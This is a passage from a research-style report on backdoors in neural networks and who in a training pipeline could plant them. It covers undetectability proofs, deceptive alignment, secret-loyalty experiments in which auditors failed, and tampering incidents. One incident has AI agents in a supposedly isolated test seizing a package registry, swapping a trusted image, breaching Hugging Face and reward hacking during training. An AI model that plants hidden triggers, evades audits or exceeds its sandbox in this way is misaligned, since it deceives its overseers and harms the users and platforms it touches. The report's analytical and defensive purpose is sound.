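But the attack works only if the bank accepts an obfuscated network as normal. If Snoogle's honest competitors release ordinary networks, an inspector can pick out Snoogle's model by its appearance without finding any backdoor. This kind of obfuscation is also far too slow for real use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

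The result extends to language models if we also assume a steganographic function, a way of writing a hidden message into a passage that still reads normally. The proof needs this assumption because text has no spare digits or faint pixel shades to hide a trigger in. These language models are obfuscated as well.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reliably find

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, also studies tampering with the random numbers, but in networks with many layers. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets the key-holder make a large change to an input while barely changing the network's output. In the bank example, a tiny change to the input reversed the answer. Two different inputs with almost the same output are called a collision. Someone could use collisions to get an altered image past a filter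 that compares a network's outputs, or to make the filter match two images it should keep apart.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa place three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix *A* of standard normal draws, which training never changes. It compresses the input from *n* numbers to a much smaller *m*.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, so nearby values stay near each other and distant ones stay apart.
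- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

Snoogle first picks a random vector *z* of +1s and −1s. It then draws each row of *A* from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that the row's inner product with *z* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*,

so the first layer barely distinguishes *x* + *z* from *x*, and the later layers can't recover the difference.

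Honestly generated matrices also have such vectors. There are 2^*n* sign vectors, so a random matrix that compresses heavily will almost certainly send a few of them very close to zero. Snoogle knows one because it picked the vector before the matrix. This procedure is slightly more likely to produce matrices with many such vectors, and most of the proof is spent showing that the number of such vectors varies little from one random matrix to the next.

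The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is therefore small, of order √(*m*/*n*) up to logarithmic factors. This bound applies even to an inspector with unlimited computing power, so it requires no assumption about hard problems. The lattice assumption is needed only to show that people without the key can't find collisions.

### What the distance costs

The distance shrinks only if the first layer discards more of the input. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, a compression ratio *n*/*m* of 100 gives a distance of √(1/100) = 0.1. An inspector who faces an even mix of clean and backdoored models then guesses right at most 55% of the time. A distance of 0.01 requires a ratio of 10,000. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At a ratio of 100, the first layer passes on about 1,500 numbers. At 10,000, it passes on 15, which is too few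 for most tasks.

So this backdoor does not meet the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, which requires a negligible advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa give an efficient test that comes close to the limit. The inspector sums the squares of all the entries of *A*, which average *mn* in total for an honest matrix. Planting the key removes almost all of each row's component along *z* and lowers that average by about *m*, which is small compared with the total's normal variation of about √(2*mn*). An inspector learns little from one such test, but could combine the evidence from a hundred independently backdoored models from the same trainer.

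The benefit to the attacker grows much faster than the drawback. The paper defines a backdoor's strength as the smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference the key-holder is left with. A backdoor is worth having only if its strength exceeds 1. Here the strength is of order 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for the distortion in later layers. For the photograph with *n*/*m* = 100, 2^100 is about 10^30, and dividing by √(*nm*) leaves about 10^26.

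By the same measure, the 2022 cosine backdoor has a strength below 1. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable and its key still works on every input, but it doesn't give Snoogle the private advantage that made the attack alarming. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their backdoor was hidden but did not analyse what someone without the key could achieve.

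In small experiments, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduces 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow some learning. In the network's output, an altered picture of an ankle boot was closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot was. But the first layer compresses the input only about threefold. At that ratio, the rough formula gives a distance of 0.57, which guarantees very little, and the paper leaves the exact figure for future work.

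A separate test measured how hard collisions are to find. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted vector produced an output of length 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03. That backdoor is much stronger than the theorem allows at this size, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer covers it. They think it plausible that no fast test would detect it, but have no proof.

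### Collisions in honest networks

According to the same paper, every honestly trained network in this class also contains extreme collisions, because a random matrix almost certainly has vectors that it sends close to zero. Under the lattice assumption, nobody, including the developer, can find these collisions. An honest and a dishonest trainer may therefore release networks with the same flaws and differ only in whether they know where one is, which inspecting the weights can't reveal.

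This partly resolves the dispute over whether the proofs apply to honest networks. For networks in this class, the proofs imply that hidden collisions exist, but not that anyone can use them. An honest developer's network becomes dangerous only if someone else chose the random numbers.

### Backdoors in finished image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to networks used in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a trained image classifier and alter its final layers. They add small changes along secret sparse directions and cover them with random noise. The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every image, that produces a signal along the first of these directions. The altered layers pass the signal on to the attacker's chosen class.

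A proof of undetectability needs a distribution of clean models, but a finished classifier is a single file. Choudhary and colleagues create a distribution by adding the noise to the original without the backdoor. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from this noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, so for a fixed number of altered layers, any efficient inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. They also prove that the noise changes almost none of the original classifier's answers if it is confident enough in them. An inspector who has the original file is in a much better position, as a later section discusses.

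Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce this distribution of noisy models. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noisy version behaves like the clean original, so a sound detector must pass it, and a detector that can't distinguish it from the backdoored model must pass that model too. This holds for a detector that must clear every harmless model. But a model hub could reject any classifier with unexplained noise in its weights. Such a rule would harm hardly any honest developers, and the theorem doesn't exclude a test that enforces it.

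The backdoor also lowered accuracy, by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points across three types of network and three sets of images, a wider range than the paper's abstract gives. In the worst case, a ResNet-18 that reads house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2% on average, while the version with noise alone stayed at 94.3%. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could identify many of these backdoored models with a labelled test set. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit, but it suggests that the theorem's guarantee is of little help to an attacker at the sizes tested.

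Existing detectors did worse than that simple check. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which all try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The trigger made the networks assign between 61% and nearly 100% of images to the attacker's class, depending on the network and the data.

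Eggen and colleagues take a different approach, without a proof that the backdoor is undetectable. Any classifier that separates deer from horses has an internal direction that leads from one to the other. They find that direction, strengthen it in a layer near the output, and design a trigger that pushes images along it. Since the network has already learned the direction, they expect the change to resemble an ordinary feature. The proof for sparse PCA doesn't apply here, because it requires a random secret direction and an inspector can estimate this one. They conjecture that detection is infeasible for an inspector who has no clean model for comparison and can't train one, and they list the missing proof among the paper's limitations.

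In 16 tests on everyday and medical images, the trigger succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. The paper calls the loss of accuracy negligible, which fits most of the results for vision transformers, but for ResNet-18 the loss reached nine points in one test. The triggers also worked on clean models between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the test, so in some tests the backdoor added little to an ordinary adversarial example.

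### Which networks the results cover

None of these results covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. The attacks through random numbers need a first layer that stays fixed, but the developers of a model like Olmo 3 adjust all its weights during training. The 2024 theorem requires the model to be obfuscated, which these developers don't do. The proof for finished networks covers image classifiers, and the transformer backdoors of Draguns and colleagues lack full white-box undetectability. A hostile trainer could still backdoor an ordinary language model with a method that has no proof of undetectability, and an inspector might miss it. The table lists what each result requires.

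| Construction | What the trainer controls | Networks covered | Assumption | Clean models used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine features, 2022 | Random numbers for the first layer | One hidden layer, first layer never trained | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | Honest runs of the same algorithm on the same data |
| Random ReLU network, 2022 | Random numbers for the first layer | One hidden layer, first layer never trained | Sparse PCA is hard, based on planted clique | Honest runs with standard normal weights |
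| Obfuscated networks, 2024 | The trained network, before its release | Any network, if the developer obfuscates it; language models also need a steganographic function | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Honestly trained networks after obfuscation |
| Compressing first layer, July 2026 | Random numbers for the first layer | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | None for closeness to honest models; hard lattice problems to stop outsiders finding collisions | Honest runs of the same training method |
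| Noise-covered changes, May 2026 | The finished weights | Image classifiers that end in fully connected ReLU layers | Sparse PCA is hard, and the original classifier is confident on most inputs | The original classifier with random noise added |
| Learned direction, May 2026 | An extra layer during training, then the finished weights | Tested on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | Conjecture only, no proof | Ordinarily trained networks, whose distribution is unknown |

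## Who in a real pipeline has the powers of the hostile trainer

Every backdoor described so far needs somebody to plant it, but some researchers have applied the same theory to models that nobody tampered with. They worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that ordinary training produces a model that behaves well when its input contains signs that it is in training and badly otherwise. Such a model would resemble a backdoored one, and the absence of those signs would be its trigger.

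In its 2024 post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that this comparison amounts to "modeling the training process as an adversary". The post accompanies *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, in which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove results about a different game from the one Goldwasser and colleagues defined. The attacker chooses a clean function, receives a random trigger, and then chooses a second function that gives the wrong output on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender therefore judges a single input while the model is running, which is easier than judging the model as a whole.

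Christiano and colleagues prove that even at this easier task, no efficient defender can reliably beat chance when the functions may be any polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker builds a function from a secret key, changes its output at one point and obfuscates the result.

ARC gives two reasons to doubt that this carries over to honest training. First, ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as that construction. Second, in the game, the attacker must use a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would always win. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training, so nothing in reality corresponds to the random choice.

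The encouraging results have the same flaw. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of weights, so for a model the size of Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, the two functions would have to disagree on far fewer than one input in 32 billion. ARC thinks deceptive models would meet this condition, because training would otherwise encounter the bad behaviour and remove it. But the defender wins by training several new models on the suspect model's answers and taking a majority vote, and the new models might be deceptive for the same reason as the old one.

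ARC still takes the impossibility result seriously because people can barely read trained networks even when nobody has hidden anything in them, so a network might be obfuscated in an informal sense. This is a good reason to expect detection to be hard, but it is much weaker than a theorem. Cryptographic obfuscation defeats every efficient method, including unknown ones, while the difficulty of reading today's networks is evidence only about the methods researchers have tried. An honest developer can also keep a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the theorem doesn't have. In the proof, anyone who holds the attacker's key can easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that the training record might help in a similar way, but offers this as a research direction and has no proof.

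### Four conditions

The dispute is much easier to settle when somebody in the pipeline really is hostile. The definitions in the last two sections then imply four conditions for a proof to cover a real case:

- **Intent.** Someone wants the behaviour to stay hidden and is willing to replace honest training with a procedure designed to hide it.
- **Control.** That person controls what the construction needs, such as the random numbers for a layer that training never changes, or the finished weights.
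- **Secrecy.** They hold a key that the inspector can't obtain.
- **A bare model.** The inspector has the finished model, or only its answers, and no clean copy or trustworthy record of the run to compare it with.

Snoogle meets all four conditions. The last is looser for the cosine backdoor, because a record of the training run helps the inspector only if it shows how Snoogle generated the random numbers.

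### Insiders and intruders

An engineer who can change a developer's training code has nearly all the control that any of the constructions requires. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with frontier models, note that such a person can also read the filters that screen the training data and write poisoned examples to get past them. Most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, and they suspect that developers check it less carefully than web pages. They rate an attack by an insider as moderately likely, but less likely than one by a nation-state, partly because prosecution is a deterrent. That deterrent may be weak, because to their knowledge nobody has tested in court whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through authorized access.

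The engineer's colleagues can inspect more than the model itself. They can read the history of the code, compare saved checkpoints and repeat part of the run. A new random number generator would show up as a change to a file, recorded under somebody's name.

An executive may be able to get around this. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior leaders because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive who decides what the reviewers see can leave them with little more than the finished weights, which is the position the proofs assume.

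An intruder, perhaps working for a foreign intelligence service, has some of the hostile trainer's powers while the break-in lasts. The intruder could train a poisoned copy elsewhere and swap it for the real file. A fingerprint of the original would expose the swap if someone had recorded it beforehand and the intruder couldn't alter the record. A swap during training is harder to detect because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to check.

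Banerjee and Aarne worry less about an attacker who edits the weights directly, because zeroed weights are easy to spot and added noise suddenly raises the model's error. Their reasoning seems right for sabotage but too optimistic for backdoors, because the noise that Choudhary and colleagues used to hide a backdoor barely affected accuracy by itself.

### Security standards built around theft

Public security frameworks for AI developers cover stealing a model in much more detail than altering one. The best developed, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND, covers keeping the weights secret. RAND (2026) has since extended it to algorithmic knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent framework for integrity (protection against secret changes) that sets out the threats, defines levels of security or gives developers concrete guidance.

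A control that works against theft may do nothing against tampering. Even if a developer makes it almost impossible to copy a huge model file out of the building, an engineer with write access can still change the file in place.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several controls aimed at changes:

- Two or more people should have to approve any change to a training dataset and any release of a model.
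- Someone independent should confirm that the released model matches the approved checkpoint.
- Training data should sit on storage that nobody can overwrite.
- Different teams should build different parts of the data filters, so that no single insider understands them all.

They acknowledge that such measures slow people down, and that dividing up the filter work means only a few researchers know the whole system. A complete record of every training step would also be enormous. The weights alone, at two bytes each, would fill about 42 petabytes over Olmo 3's roughly 650,000 steps.

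These measures don't help much if executives are exempt. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that developers treat the integrity of the pipeline as a security problem and apply strict access rules to executives too.

### Models loyal to one person

The concern about executives comes largely from research on secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without users, operators or auditors knowing. The principal might be a state or an executive at the company that built the model.

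An ordinary backdoor connects one trigger to one action. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes loyalties that range from responding to a fixed trigger to judging when to act, and from carrying out one set action to choosing among many. If a model chooses both when to act and what to do, there may be no trigger for an inspector to find.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and state actors as the most worrying candidates. Leaders can access the training systems and use internal models that don't refuse requests, and they will be among the last people automation replaces.

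In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small examples of secretly loyal models to test whether auditors could detect the loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight language model, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The model was meant to encourage users to act on extreme views they expressed if doing so would benefit a particular politician. It was meant to refuse in similar conversations that involved other politicians or no extreme views.

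The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three model sizes, and in at most 2.5% of the near misses. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models, including asking about the loyalty outright and writing the start of the model's answer. None revealed anything when the auditor didn't know who the principal was, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation to look for. When the auditor did know the principal, the highest detection rate was 17%. Each method was tested on only 30 answers per model, so a true detection rate of up to about 10% could easily have produced a zero.

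On this evidence, it doesn't help defenders much that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary they can look for, though the ICML paper gives this as one reason the threat is addressable. The auditors did better with the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how worrying random training conversations were, and it picked out poisoned ones even when they made up about 3% of the data, although its accuracy fell as poisoned conversations became rarer.

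The loyalty stayed hidden without any cryptography when auditors could only talk to the models, and was easier to detect when they could read the training data. The experiment didn't include tests of the weights. An executive who wanted to protect such a loyalty would have good reason to keep auditors away from the training data.

### AI agents that write training code

Developers increasingly give the work of training models to other models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' published figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide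 on releases.

Such an agent can have as much control over a training run as a human engineer. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models probably still couldn't tamper with a successor's training, while Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk could begin now. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) criticises government agencies because their rules on insider risk don't yet cover AI models.

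Intent is the uncertain condition here. Investigators can at least look for a human saboteur's motive, but nobody can reliably tell whether a model has goals of its own. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from some models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

An agent would have difficulty keeping a backdoor key secret, though. If the developer records everything the agent writes, a key it generated is probably in the logs. The defender would then have the key, though a person reading 50 transcripts a week might never see it.

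### Rented machines and shared training runs

A company that rents all its computing from one provider is in much the same position as the bank. It chooses the code and the data, but the provider runs the code, draws the random numbers and returns the weights. If the network is of the kind the proof covers, a hostile provider could carry out the cosine attack exactly as described. The company's main defence is to repeat some of the work on machines elsewhere, but a lack of other machines may be why it rented from the provider.

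In decentralised training, many parties share the work, so each controls much less of it than a single trainer would. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested how little control an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They split a language model with a billion weights into four blocks of layers and gave the attacker control of the second. The attacker sees neither the text going into the model nor the text coming out. But the starting model is public, so the attacker can work out in advance how to change that block, then add the change gradually during the shared run.

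The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger word, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. Further safety training reduced the backdoor's success only to about 60%. The model's error on finance questions, its actual task, hardly changed. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from the company where two of the researchers work, reports that the error jumped visibly when the attacker added the whole change at once.

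No proof covers this attack. Ersoy and colleagues checked that the error curve looked normal but didn't try to detect the backdoor in the weights, and their trigger is an ordinary word that anyone might guess. Someone who repeated one of the tampered steps would also find a change in the block that the training data couldn't have produced.

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes checks for shared runs of this type, on the assumption that fewer than half of the workers responsible for each block are malicious. That assumption fails in the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, where one node held the whole block. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) shows that in shared reinforcement learning, a few malicious workers can get honest workers' models to produce the attackers' text. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants exchange adapters, and an attacker can follow the protocol perfectly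 while training on poisoned data. A single recipient may not be able to detect this, so in the proposed defence, everyone who received the same adapter compares findings.

An owner who hands out the work one step at a time has more options. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, assume that honest training steps gradually remove a backdoor. The owner picks a trainer at random for each step and verifies a small share of the steps. The owner also keeps the schedule private, because an attacker who knew when training would end could poison the last few steps.

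How well this works depends on how quickly honest steps undo the damage. Suppose a fifth of the trainers are malicious and a backdoor takes ten malicious steps. If honest steps leave partial progress intact, the attacker needs 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 steps on average. If a single honest step erases it, the attacker needs ten malicious steps in a row, which takes about 12 million steps on average. Seddik and colleagues treat these two cases as the limits, and a real run would fall between them.

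Random checks add to this. If 10% of steps are checked, an attacker who tampers with ten steps has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of escaping detection, and one who tampers with fifty has about a 0.5% chance. In experiments, verifying 10% of the steps and penalising trainers caught tampering suppressed the backdoors without making the model worse. But a sole provider performs every step, so there are no steps by honest trainers to remove a backdoor.

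### Publishers, fine-tuners and people who only supply data

The publisher of a checkpoint is the closest real counterpart to Snoogle. A hostile publisher controlled everything before release and decides what else to disclose. If the publisher offers the model only through an interface, the signature backdoor applies whatever the network's internal structure. If users can download the weights, only the white-box proofs apply, and these cover only the restricted kinds of network described in the last section.

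A fine-tuner who uploads an altered model has similar control over the new version. But when the base model is public, anyone can compare the two files. A later section covers what they can learn from the comparison.

Someone who can only contribute data has the fewest of the hostile trainer's powers. They choose neither the code nor the random numbers, and can't be sure that their documents will get past the filters, but they may still succeed. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights. They calculate that if the same number sufficed for a far larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker facing a filter that caught 99.9% of the poison would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.0003% of the total. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

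In simple versions of this attack, the secret trigger appears in plain text in the developer's own dataset. Banerjee and Aarne describe newer methods that avoid this. With one of them, even a language model given an exact description of the attack failed to filter out the poisoned examples. That result is empirical and applies to particular filters. None of the proofs about undetectable backdoors covers an attacker who supplies only data.

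| Position | What they control | What the defender still holds | How closely the proofs fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with write access | Code, data, random numbers, checkpoints | Code history, logs, earlier checkpoints, the means to repeat steps | Enough control, but the records may expose them |
| Executive | The same, plus influence over reviews | Records the executive can't suppress | Close if reviewers see only the weights |
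| Intruder in the cluster | Whatever they can reach during the break-in | Records from before it, or stored elsewhere | Close only if they also alter the records |
| AI agent writing training code | The code and data it works on | Transcripts of its work, plus everything in the engineer's row | Intent uncertain, and the key may be in the logs |
| Sole compute provider | All the machines, the random numbers, the returned weights | Its own code and data | Close if the owner can't repeat any steps |
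| One node in a shared run | One block of layers, or some of the steps | The other nodes' work, sometimes a private schedule | No proof applies |
| Publisher of a checkpoint | Everything before release | The weights or an interface, and whatever the publisher discloses | Closest, and complete for a classifier behind an interface |
| Fine-tuner | Every change to the base model | The base model, if it is public | Weakened by the comparison |
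| Data contributor | Some of the documents | The full dataset, the code and every checkpoint | No proof applies |

The theorems describe a real threat only if someone who handled the model was hostile, since otherwise nobody planted a backdoor or holds a key. A hostile party isn't enough, because in most of these positions the attacker lacks some of the control that a proof requires or the defender has evidence that the proof assumes is unavailable. But the attackers in the experiments by Ersoy and colleagues and by Lamerton and Roger had no proof that their backdoors were undetectable, and the backdoors still got past the checks that a busy developer would be most likely to run.

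## Recorded tampering with training runs and model distribution

Most of the publicly recorded tampering is cruder than those experiments. Some cases are confirmed, some rest on one side's account, and a few are demonstrations that the researchers themselves announced.

### Insiders

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of its AI models. The company was responding to a report circulating on WeChat, and it called a rumour that the incident had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance had already dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode later reported that the company accused him of tampering with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were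 allocated.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. In a podcast that month, Tian admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or stall a colleague's jobs. He said he did this about five times in ten days because he objected to how the colleague treated others. He denied some of the wider accusations.

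Several former colleagues responded with a much more serious account. *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), sets out their allegations and notes that they give only one side. The colleagues date the first interference to March 2024, in a small image-generation project. Someone had allegedly added noise to the numbers representing each text description, then rescaled them so that the usual summary statistics still looked normal. The monitoring software raised no alarm, but the model couldn't learn which words went with which pictures. The researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system.

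The former colleagues say the interference then moved to a video-generation project that ran on hundreds of processors. Failures were rare and random, and a suspect machine worked perfectly when engineers tested it alone. One alleged change made the order of the training data depend on the current time, so nobody could repeat a failed run exactly. Engineers investigated in shifts around the clock, and Tian allegedly attended the meetings where they discussed what to check next.

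On 30 July, an engineer examining a machine that kept failing found that someone had altered its copy of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. Its login records listed only the machine's owners and Tian. The next day, the team found what they describe as sabotage scripts in his personal directory. The tampering therefore went undiscovered for up to two months by ByteDance's dates, or about four and a half months by the former colleagues' dates.

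If their account is accurate, the saboteur had much of the control that the previous section attributes to an engineer, and hid the changes from the measurements the team was watching. But comparing the installed PyTorch files with the official public ones would have exposed the altered library. The alleged aim also differed from a backdoor's, because the changes made training fail.

The former colleagues had tried a model of Tian's own through an internal chat service and liked the results. They now also allege that the service was running PixArt, a public model from other developers. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this when ifeng published its report. If the allegation is true, it shows that people can learn little about a model's origin by using it through an interface.

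Another insider case from 2024 ended in a criminal conviction. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang, whose company had moved his department's files to a new cluster and told staff to stop using the old one. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his password, which still worked. He failed to find his department's folder, ordered the deletion of another department's files and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes, including models and their training data, and stopped the other department's projects. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

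### Software that training code depends on

An outsider can reach a training run through the software it depends on. In December 2022, the nightly test version of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept in its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software, and the installer downloaded the public copy instead. The package collected system details and files from users' home directories, including the keys they used to log in to other machines. The PyTorch team learned of it on 30 December and warned everyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux since 25 December. The stable version was unaffected.

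In a similar incident in December 2024, attackers abused the automated build system of Ultralytics, a company that makes popular image-recognition software, to put a cryptocurrency miner in its PyPI package. The miner was absent from the public source code, so checking only that code would not have revealed it. Users noticed unusually heavy processor use, and the maintainers removed the first infected versions within about a day. More infected versions followed a few days later.

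In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript programs. The code stole passwords and access tokens, and tried to use any AI coding assistants on the victim's machine to find more. The malicious versions stayed online for about five hours. In March 2026, attackers did much the same with LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call language models from many companies. A developer noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code made his computer run out of memory.

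Malicious code inside a training job can generally do whatever the job can, including changing the weights. These attackers therefore had more power over models than they are known to have used. Passwords and computing power are worth money immediately, while a backdoor has value only if somebody deploys the model where the attacker can reach it.

### Files and names on model hubs

Some older model file formats can run code when a user loads the file. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code of this kind, though researchers may have uploaded some as tests. The attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

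Other attackers rely on a trusted name. In May 2026, a repository that posed as an OpenAI release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and installed a program that stole passwords from Windows machines. Hugging Face removed it after a report from the AI security company HiddenLayer. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) explains that the repository downloaded the harmful part only when someone ran it, so a scan of the stored files would have missed it. CipherWatch reports 244,000 affected users, but this is hard to confirm because hub statistics can include automated downloads. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* suggests that hubs should check who is entitled to publish under a well-known name.

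Software can fetch the wrong model even when it uses the correct name. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded their own files under them. Software that still referred to the old names then fetched the researchers' files, including on cloud services run by Google and Microsoft. In 2024, HiddenLayer showed how someone could hijack a Hugging Face tool that converts models to a safer format. Both cases were demonstrations, although SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* describes HiddenLayer's as a real attack.

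In the best-known demonstration, in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, under an account name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The model answered most other questions normally, and its benchmark scores barely changed.

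PoisonGPT has no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the edited fact would get the false answer. But an inspector who didn't know which fact to check would probably miss it, for the same reason that the bank's random test applications miss Snoogle's trigger. The public learned about the edit because Mithril Security announced it. A user who had a fingerprint of the original GPT-J file could have detected the substitution without querying the model.

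### Clusters and hosting platforms

In early 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that attackers had broken into thousands of servers running Ray, a tool that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray didn't require a password by default, and its developers considered security the user's responsibility. The attacks, which Oligo called ShadowRay, had been going on for about seven months. According to SC Media, the attackers stole data and used the servers for their own purposes.

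In the largest recent case, the intruders were AI agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents could install software only through an internal package registry, a server that keeps copies of public packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator rights over this registry on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the on-call staff decided to let the test continue. The registry failed under the load on 4 July. Investigators found the intrusion on 5 July, nine days after it began.

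OpenAI fixed that vulnerability, but the agents found others. Starting on 9 July, some agents replaced a trusted software image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) with one of their own, which the registry stored under the trusted name. A test machine that requested the trusted image would have run the agents' code. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had fetched or run the replacement.

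The agents also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They edited one of Hugging Face's private repositories and submitted the edit for inclusion in its software, but no release included it.

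Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several suspicious signals. On 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications on the site). The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the agents accessed five datasets apparently connected with the test and affected no other public models or datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

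Hugging Face made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said was "verified clean". A company can rebuild its own packages from source and compare the results. Verifying more than a million models that other people uploaded is much harder, because the hub may have no independent record of what each file should contain. The agents had also found 14 users' credentials and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Someone with such a credential could probably replace a model, and the change would look like an ordinary update by its owner. Nothing suggests that the agents did this, but a lack of evidence of tampering gives less assurance than a check of every file would.

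The episode may have affected OpenAI's own training more directly. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the intrusion while agents could use the registry as an improvised message board and reach the internet through it. According to Axios, OpenAI found that models in some training runs had earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can reinforce the behaviour. Nobody planned this and it involved no trigger, but it shows how uncontrolled access during training can change a model's behaviour without anyone editing its weights.

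### What the attackers wanted

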